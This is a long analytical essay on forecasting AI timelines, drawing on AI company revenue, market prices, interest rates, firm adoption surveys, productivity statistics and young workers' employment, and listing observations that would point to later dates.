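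Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues should be compared with care because the companies record sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of some sales of this kind. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who thinks OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by only 6–10%. The difference hardly affects growth rates unless the share of sales through cloud providers changes.

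### Anthropic's growth rate or OpenAI's

You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. The total grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026.

Combined revenue growth can accelerate even if neither company's growth does. Suppose OpenAI starts at $21 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts at $9 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. In spring 2026, Todd asked what would happen once Anthropic earned most of the revenue. It might keep growing tenfold a year, which would be a real acceleration for the industry, or it might slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold because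 it could no longer grow by taking customers from its rival.

Results since then favour the slower rate. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* gives Anthropic's quarterly growth as 132%, 144% and then 47%. The last figure equals 4.6-fold growth a year. The run rate rose only 9% in August and September together, then 14% in October, and October's pace equals 4.9-fold a year. Such growth is still extraordinary for a company of Anthropic's size, but it is less than half the company's old rate and not far above OpenAI's. Growth of roughly three- to fivefold a year is now a better basis for extrapolation than the industry's 7.5-fold.

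### From revenue to a date

In August 2026, as one way to date an Automated Coder (AC), the AI Futures Project fitted a curve from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

later revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in ECI points ÷ 15)

If the index rises by 14 points a year, the formula gives 8.6-fold annual growth, or 71% a quarter. The forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used medians of five- to sevenfold, or 50–63% a quarter. Anthropic's next results supported their expectation of slower growth, with quarterly growth of 47%, slightly below even their lower figure.

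The forecasters also had to guess the leading company's revenue when AC arrived. Kokotajlo's revenue estimates put AC close to May 2028, the date his uplift estimates gave. Revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year from $65 billion in August 2026 would reach between $1.1 trillion and $2 trillion by then, so his guess was probably in roughly that range.

The table below starts from Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion at the end of October 2026 and shows when it would reach several possible levels for AC.

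| Run rate at AC | Threefold growth a year | Fivefold | Sevenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | January 2028 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| $1 trillion | February 2029 | May 2028 | February 2028 |
| $3 trillion | February 2030 | January 2029 | September 2028 |
| $10 trillion | March 2031 | October 2029 | April 2029 |

A tenfold error in the revenue level moves the date by 17 months if revenue grows fivefold a year, and by 25 months if it grows threefold. There is little evidence to narrow the range. AC depends on what AI can do inside one company. That company might keep its best model for its own engineers and reach AC while revenue is still low. Revenue could also pass $1 trillion because AI does a lot of routine office work, while software engineers are still needed. This makes revenue a weaker guide to AC than uplift.

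The revenue level is less arbitrary for transformative AI, because a company earning $10 trillion a year would take in a sizeable share of the world's output. You and Bye calculate that AI revenue would match the current world economy if it tripled every year for about six more years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it implies that either growth will slow within about six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

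### Growth without better AI

Revenue can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the models can do, and price is the easiest of these to check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain very little of the slowdown. Todd thinks competition from freely available models usually keeps prices below what AI is worth to its users, in which case revenue understates how useful AI is.

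A company can also earn more by shifting computing power from research to serving customers. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025, so serving customers took about 40% of the total. Raising that share to 80% could double revenue with no improvement in the models, and would bring every date in the fivefold column forward by five months. It would also leave less computing power for building the next model, so the extra revenue would be a sign of slower progress later.

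Shortages have the opposite effect. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the ratio of the company's revenue to its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic probably paid so much extra because it had more demand than it could serve, so a lack of chips may explain part of the slowdown. If so, growth should pick up as the long-term capacity comes online.

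Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from other AI companies that pay for Claude's answers and use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the filings leave unclear how much revenue comes from distillation. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules, by distilling or in other ways, provided 5–7% of revenue. Losing all of them would delay the dates in the fivefold column by only about two weeks. Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers matters more. The five largest provided about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, though their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

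Diffusion, the spread of existing technology to new users, is the hardest cause of revenue growth to separate from progress. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. They compare the recent boom with the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before slowing to threefold the next year. Coding agents may have become good enough for widespread use in late 2025 and set off a similar burst of growth. In that case, the slowdown since summer reflects slower adoption among coding customers and is weak evidence about whether the next model will open up another kind of work.

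### Users, tokens and spending per customer

According to Sacra, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026. Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI but a higher revenue run rate. User counts don't measure how much each person uses a product, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts the same as an engineer who has agents working all day.

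According to Anthropic's filings, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months provided 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The large customers spent an average of roughly $2.2 million each, and the small ones $230. Doubling the number of small customers would raise revenue by 26%, and could happen without any improvement in what AI can do.

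Spending by existing customers is more informative. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Total revenue over the preceding 12 months had grown about thirteenfold, so if the figures are comparable, existing customers accounted for roughly two-thirds of the growth. Some of them will have given Claude longer and harder tasks, which is what a timeline forecaster wants to know. Others will have extended a successful trial from one team to the whole firm, which is diffusion again. Figures for spending per employee who uses the tools would help separate the two.

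Token counts have a different weakness, which is that they can rise even when spending or the number of users doesn't. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5, so a customer who switches to the cheaper model can use five times as many tokens for the same money. A model that thinks for longer also uses more tokens on the same task. In one experiment, Anthropic ran about 950 agents on biological data for 21 hours, and they used 210 million tokens. A few thousand such experiments would add hundreds of billions of tokens to the total without any new users. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, warns that its token rankings don't translate directly into requests, users or spending.

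### Prices as other people's forecasts

Investors and suppliers bet on how useful AI will become, so prices and spending plans reveal something about their expectations. But they read the same benchmark results and revenue reports as forecasters, so their bets are another interpretation of that evidence rather than new evidence about AI.

The rental price of computing power is the closest of these to a direct measurement. Todd reasons that if AI could do a remote worker's job, companies would bid up the rent on the chips that run it until it about matched the wages of the workers they replaced. In spring 2026, an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If each did work worth a $50 hourly wage, the chip could rent for as much as $500 an hour. The gap shows that buyers were still far from valuing a chip as highly as ten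 employees. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. The rise showed that demand was outrunning supply, though delays in building data centres could also have contributed.

Capital spending shows what companies expect over several years. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. About $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, which means an average of $117 billion a year after September 2027. If revenue stays at 1.72 times computing costs, Anthropic needs about $200 billion a year to support that spending, only two and a half times its October run rate. The commitments are therefore consistent with a sharp slowdown in growth.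 They are a minimum, since the company can always buy more, but they are not evidence that it expects trillions in revenue by 2028.

Share prices are noisier. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after seeing some of its finances. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company was briefly worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading and closed at $1.75 trillion, a fall of about an eighth with no comparable change in AI's abilities.

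Even the closing price doesn't require very fast growth. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth six times its revenue in five years. The company would then need $470 billion in revenue, which means growth of 42% a year. Someone who expects fivefold growth should think the shares are very cheap, unless competition or computing costs will absorb the profits.

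Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, may record expectations about the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that these rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason still. In either case, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. A standard formula in economics expresses this as:

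real interest rate ≈ ρ + γ × *g* + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Long-term real interest rates were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

In the formula, a modest chance of transformative AI raises real interest rates only slightly. With an impatience of 1%, a γ of 1, no risk of extinction and ordinary growth of 2% a year, the 30-year real rate is 3%. If everyone is certain that growth will jump to 20% after ten years, the rate rises to 15%. But if they give the jump a 10% chance, the rate is only 3.3%, and at 50% it is 5.2%. A bond's payout matters most to people in the future where they are still relatively poor, so that future largely determines its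 price. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard an AI boom as nearly certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

The main objection to inferring AI timelines from interest rates is that investors may be wrong, and those who know better can do little to correct the price. A trader who expects transformative AI in 15 years can bet on higher rates, but she may lose money for most of that time while others remain unconvinced. Even if she is right, she has less reason to bet, because her winnings would be worth little to her once AI had made everyone rich or killed everyone. This makes bond markets a poor guide to AI timelines, even if they price next year's inflation well.

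Bond yields rose in autumn 2026. That is the direction the theory predicts, but higher expected inflation, government deficits and the AI companies' own borrowing would also push yields up. Without a way to separate these causes, the rise is little reason to change a timeline.

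## Workplace adoption, productivity and employment

Workplace surveys, productivity statistics and employment records measure what AI has done to the economy so far, whereas market prices reflect what investors expect it to do. These measures usually lag, because firms have to buy a tool, learn to use it and reorganise their work before national statistics change. They are therefore much more informative about transformative AI than about an Automated Coder.

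### How AI use spreads

The share of firms using a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people have seen the technology work, fastest around the middle, and slowly again when the remaining firms are those with the least use for it. The simplest version is:

share using it = ceiling / (1 + e^(−*r* × (*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t*₀ is the date when use reaches half its ceiling, and *r* determines how quickly use spreads. Early on, curves with very different ceilings look almost the same.

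The best series for American firms comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks every two weeks whether a business used AI in any function in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census data, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The figure for 1 November was 25.0%, after the Bureau had reworded the question.

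An S-curve through the November 2025 and early October figures reaches 50% of firms around the end of 2028 if its ceiling is 100%. With a ceiling of 60%, it reaches 50% a year later and then nearly stops rising. In October 2027 the two curves are at 35% and 34%, about one percentage point apart. One survey in February 2026 was 1.4 points below the previous one, a larger difference than the gap between the curves, so another year of data probably won't show which ceiling is right.

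The series shows that adoption sped up during 2026. The share, averaged over three surveys at a time to reduce noise, rose 2.3 percentage points in the 20 weeks to mid-April and 4.4 points in the next 22 weeks. An S-curve steepens at this stage, but the curve with a 100% ceiling explains only a small part of the acceleration. Better products and pressure to keep up with competitors are possible causes.

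Firms also seem able to predict their own adoption a few months ahead. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison described by TechInformed, over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In 2023, however, firms had expected adoption to grow much faster than it did. Forecasters can use the survey's question about planned use as an early estimate of adoption over the next two quarters, though the evidence for its accuracy covers only one period.

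### Having a tool and using it

Surveys taken at about the same time give very different adoption rates because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of business executives. The table adds a figure that weights firms by their number of employees, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The last row comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

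| What the survey counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it at work daily | November 2025 | 12% |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
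| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each, none of which use AI, and one firm with 1,000 workers, of whom 100 use it. Only 1% of firms use AI, but 50% of workers are at a firm that does, and 5% use it themselves. All three are correct measures of AI adoption. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

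This difference seems to explain less of the gap between the Census figure of 18% and the executives' 78% than the considerable share Allen attributes to it. The Census Bureau's own figure weighted by employees is 32%, which leaves 46 of the 60 points unexplained. Allen's other suggestions probably account for much of the rest. Census respondents may mention AI only when its use is substantial, and executives may know more about what their firm does or feel pressure to report using AI.

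McKinsey's respondents are less representative, since more than a third of those whose organisation's size is known work for one with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey is more useful for its questions about how far adoption has gone. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 44% of respondents say their organisation is scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. A survey of small firms shows a similar gap between using AI and depending on it. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme use AI, but only 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations.

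Hours of use are a better guide to economic effects than the number of users. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled a person's speed during those hours, it would raise their output over a 40-hour week by less than 4%.

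Allen's figures also show that use spread in 2025 without becoming more intensive. The share of workers using generative AI rose from 31% to 41% in a year, and the share using it daily rose from 9% to 12%, so about three in ten users were daily users in both years. If AI is becoming able to take over more of a typical job, that proportion should eventually rise. These figures predate most of the 2026 models, so the next comparable survey will be more informative.

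### Whether diffusion has to be slow

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. The spread of products depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change, so a better model does little to speed it up.

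Their main precedent is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. Many factory owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new ways of organising staff and a lot of experimentation.

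Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory, a sufficiently capable AI could read a firm's manuals, write the software that connects it to older systems, and teach employees to work with it. It might also require less redesign, because it could take over a remote worker's job using the same email account and documents. To do all this, it would have to learn a particular firm's habits, which current systems still do poorly.

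The 2026 McKinsey survey has some evidence on both sides of whether AI is making itself easier to adopt. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because coding agents let it build the software itself, so AI has started to reduce the cost of custom software, which is one cost of adopting new technology. But the share of organisations scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among those with revenue of at least $1 billion and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If agents could largely deploy themselves, smaller organisations should have benefited most, because they have fewer specialists.

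Tinkoff and colleagues also find that nearly three-quarters of firms reporting large financial gains from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the history of electricity well, but only 92 firms reported such gains, and firms that profit from AI may simply have more money and enthusiasm for reorganising.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion is strongest for AI that still needs people to install and supervise it. It is weaker for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would be as good as the best consultants and engineers at planning its own deployment. Laws, liability and construction time could still cause long delays. But someone who expects current tools to take 20 years to spread can consistently expect a much shorter delay once Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives. Forecasters should therefore not base the gap between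 their AGI and transformative AI forecasts solely on the slow diffusion of today's AI.

### Why productivity statistics respond late

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) explains why a major new technology can lower measured productivity (output per hour of work) before raising it. Firms have to spend time designing new processes and training staff, and national statistics mostly don't count the value this creates as output.

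Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. Measured output falls from 100 to 90 units, although those ten are building an asset. In the second year, everyone returns to normal work and the new processes raise output per person by 8%. Measured output rises by 20%, from 90 to 108 units. The statistics understate the firm's performance in the first year and overstate its improvement in the second, so measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

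The theory can explain why AI's effects are hard to find, but people can also use it to excuse their absence for too long. We would expect low productivity growth whether firms were making useful hidden investments or wasting their money. Economists still disagree about which is closer to the truth. Fortune (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's models give much lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity than Brynjolfsson's.

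A forecaster can test the J-curve by checking whether firms that reorganised early later outperform others. In the McKinsey survey, the share of high performers stayed at about 6% between 2025 and 2026, and the share of respondents attributing any operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. This is slight evidence against a quick payoff. A year may be too short for a large company to reorganise and see the results, but if the same firms show no gain by 2028, hidden investment will be a much weaker explanation for the lack of gains.

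#### A gain that would be hard to see

If 40% of workers save 5% of their time by using AI, the economy needs 2% fewer hours to produce the same output, so output per hour rises by about 2%. If this happens over three years, it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Suppose growth normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point. A three-year average then has a standard error of 0.58 points (1 ÷ √3), only slightly smaller than the 0.7-point effect of AI. A three-year average exactly 0.7 points above the old average would be only about twice as probable if AI added 0.7 points to growth as if it added nothing.

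The table shows how long a steady gain would have to last to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for detecting an effect. The first row uses the average forecast of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues.

| Gain over three years | Added growth per year | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (executives' forecast) | 0.5 points | 19 |
| 2.0% (40% of workers save 5% of their time) | 0.7 points | 9 |
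| 4.2% (40% save 10%) | 1.4 points | 3 |
| 8.7% (40% save 20%) | 2.8 points | 1 |

A modest effect would therefore not be detectable in national statistics for most of a decade, but a large one would show up almost at once. If AI increased economic growth tenfold, the change would be obvious without a statistical test. The cases in between are harder to interpret, because AI may already save many people time even though the national figures could easily have been the same without it.

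The example also assumes that workers turn all the time they save into extra output. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, which is more than twice the share who saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Individuals may overestimate their gains, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. They may also finish early and wait for a colleague or a customer.

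#### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for this loss between individual work and finished products because programmers leave detailed records of both. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase to match.

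If the two figures describe comparable developers, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. In the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used to estimate uplift at Anthropic, this implies a weight of about a quarter for coding, rather than the half used in the simplest version. An eightfold increase in code would then speed up the work by about 1.7x instead of 2.8x. The comparison is rough, because a company training AI models works differently from developers who release software to the public, but it is still a reason to prefer the lower estimates of uplift when the only evidence is the amount of code.

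Counting public releases also misses some of AI's benefit. When a firm uses coding agents to build a tool it would once have bought, nobody outside the firm downloads the result. The McKinsey figures suggest this has become common. Downloads also depend on users' attention, which doesn't double when developers can write twice as many apps. A better measure of how much AI helps programmers would be the number of projects completed inside firms, including internal tools, and how many are still in use a year later.

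### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment might respond to AI before productivity does, because a firm can stop hiring junior staff without reorganising everything else. The best-known evidence comes from the "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates that study with data to June 2026. The paper uses records from ADP, which processes payrolls for many American employers. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, then compares employment in the two most exposed groups with the other three since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

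Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no widespread job loss across the economy.

The gap seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but has grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. These patterns are consistent with what language models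 do well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

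#### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly also jobs that people can do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. The paper uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Each measure, when tested alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations relative to barely exposed ones.

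Lambert and Schindler then put the measures of remote work and AI into the same equation to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. The effect of remote work remained about as large, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. A plausible reason for the remote work effect is that junior employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from a distance. As a further check, they found that firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar ones that hadn't.

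The timing also supports remote work as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). In jobs that require physical presence, such as nursing, the gap between young and older workers widened in 2020 and then returned to normal.

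Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work and when they exclude technology firms. The gap has continued to widen through mid-2026, which is harder to explain by a one-off move to remote work in 2020. Lambert and Schindler measure the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, while the payroll study counts how many young people have jobs. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could have added to it later. Forked Lightning's title also suggests that remote work turned junior office tasks into a form that AI could take over.

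#### No spike in graduate unemployment

Unemployment among new graduates should jump if AI is shutting young people out of work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in government survey data for June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. There was still no significant increase when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, which added almost two percentage points to the rate. They found some evidence of higher unemployment only in occupations suited to remote work.

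This result is consistent with the 19% gap, because young people can take other jobs. Suppose 40% of workers aged 22–25 were in exposed occupations in 2022. If employment then fell by 11% in those occupations and grew by 10% in all others, total employment in the age group would still have risen by nearly 2%. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's finding is therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment but weak evidence against a gradual shift between occupations.

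Employers' plans are also a poor guide to what will happen. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, while 39% expected future cuts. If respondents are wrong by the same proportion again, about 17% will see cuts. News stories about planned cuts deserve a similar discount.

### Which forecasts these figures should move

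Most of the evidence about young workers should barely affect timelines for AI capabilities. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that would show that models can do much of the junior work that relies on written knowledge, which test results had already suggested. The gap matters more for forecasting transformative AI, because it helps show how quickly firms adopt a new capability.

A similar decline among experienced workers would be more informative about capability. Their advantage comes largely from knowledge gained through practice, which is hard to test and which AI systems are said to lack. If firms with strong sales began replacing experienced staff with AI and the quality of work stayed the same, that would be evidence that AI had acquired some of this knowledge or could do the work without it. It would be relevant to Top-Expert-Dominating AI as well as to economic effects. A forecaster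 would first have to rule out recessions, outsourcing and remote work as causes, since they can also reduce employment in particular occupations.

Among the adoption figures, the share of large organisations scaling AI agents comes closest to measuring capability, because agents that fail too often rarely get past a trial. The share also depends on price and on what respondents mean by "scaling". One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. An increase in the number of hours agents work unsupervised, per employee, would be better evidence, if a survey collected it.

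The overall share of firms using AI, measured productivity and unemployment are mainly evidence about when AI will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed changes in jobs and productivity, but should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do.

A sharp rise in these series is therefore much more informative than a flat stretch. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% for fast progress in AI capabilities. She sees a 20% chance that half of US firms will report using AI by the end of 2027 if progress is fast, and a 5% chance if it is slow. If adoption reaches that level, the likelihood ratio is 4, and she should move to 80%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.95, or 0.84, and she should move only to 46%, because slow adoption was likely in either case.

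A short flat stretch in the data can be misleading. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely shared chart from 2025 that seemed to show large American firms giving up on AI. The share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI had fallen from about 14% to 12% in a couple of months, but by October 2026 it was 41%. A broader survey question accounts for part of that increase, but under the broader question alone, the share still rose from about 30% to 41% between February and October. The longest time horizon METR had measured also grew by nearly half in the months just after the dip.

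## Evidence that would point to later dates

The dip in the Census figures became news because somebody charted it, but most evidence of slow progress gets no such publicity. Companies publish scores when they launch new models, but nobody makes a similar announcement when an expected ability fails to appear. A forecaster who reacts only to announcements will see most of the evidence for early dates and miss much of the evidence for later ones.

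### What silence is worth

Suppose a forecaster starts the year with a 50% probability on fast AI progress and is waiting for a particular result. She gives it a 60% chance of arriving within the year if progress is fast and 20% if progress is slow. If the result arrives, she should move to 75%. If the year ends without it, she should drop to 33%. But the first month without the result should lower her probability only from 50% to 48.6%, a change that is easy to ignore.

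A forecaster starts the year 50% confident in fast progress. If she updates when a result that would support it arrives, but not when it fails to arrive, she has a 40% chance of ending the year at 75% and a 60% chance of staying at 50%. Her expected confidence at the end of the year is therefore 60%, an increase of ten points for no good reason.

The absence of a result is strong evidence for later dates only if the result was probable by now. A forecaster might start at 50% on fast progress and give a result a 6% chance of arriving within a year if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow. Its arrival would raise her estimate to 75%, but a year without it would lower her estimate only to 49%. AI doesn't yet run a large company, but this is weak evidence for later dates because few people expected it by now.

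A lack of reported results can also mean that nobody tried or that nobody published. In July 2026, Wiblin was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics, though he allowed that few people might be trying (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026). Three months later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. A lack of results is much better evidence when somebody runs the same test on a schedule and reports failures.

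### Observations that would favour later dates

Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon. The observations below could provide such an indicator. Their thresholds are rough judgements, set well short of what current trends predict.

| Observation | Threshold | Mechanism |
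|---|---|---|
| Slower gains over several releases | The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by less than 8 points in a year, instead of 14 | Reasoning training has delivered most of its gains |
| Falling returns to compute | Two companies each use about ten times more training compute and gain under 3 ECI points, instead of 5 to 10 | Scale no longer buys much ability |
| A limit on chips, power or data | The leading developers' computing power grows less than twofold in a year | Training runs and experiments both grow more slowly |
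| Uplift levelling off | A repeat of METR's Anthropic study in late 2027 finds progress still no more than 1.9 times the old rate | Work that AI doesn't speed up holds back the rest |
| A lasting gap on tasks without clear feedback | At the end of 2027, models fully complete under 10% of simulated month-long office projects, though they pass a working month on METR's tasks | Skill at checkable work doesn't spread to other work |

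The uplift threshold uses the pace of progress because researchers can become far more productive without AI improving any faster. A researcher told Wiblin that some of his PhD work, which took him a year a decade ago, would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. But progress in the field had stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems were harder.

Wiblin considers AI's weaker performance on messy tasks the strongest argument for later dates. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders now prefer the human's answer over Claude Fable 5's in less than 5% of comparisons. But on AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganised files, Fable 5 fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

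Businesses run by AI have also struggled. Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI missed food orders and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so one loss-making café is weak evidence. Models are also getting better at running a simulated vending machine business. They now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, while the test's makers think a good human player could make over $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take AI past that level.

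Wiblin points out that there is no common scale for measuring whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is growing. There is some reason to expect it to narrow soon. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, suspects that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, which he thinks advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Pretraining improved sharply in 2026. If he is right, judgement should improve in 2027, so a lack of improvement then would be stronger evidence for later dates than a lack of improvement now.

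### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a shortage of computing power would delay longer time horizons. They assume that horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. This gives:

growth of horizon = *k* × (growth of training compute + *m* × growth of experimental compute)

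Here *k* measures how strongly horizons respond to compute, and *m* measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

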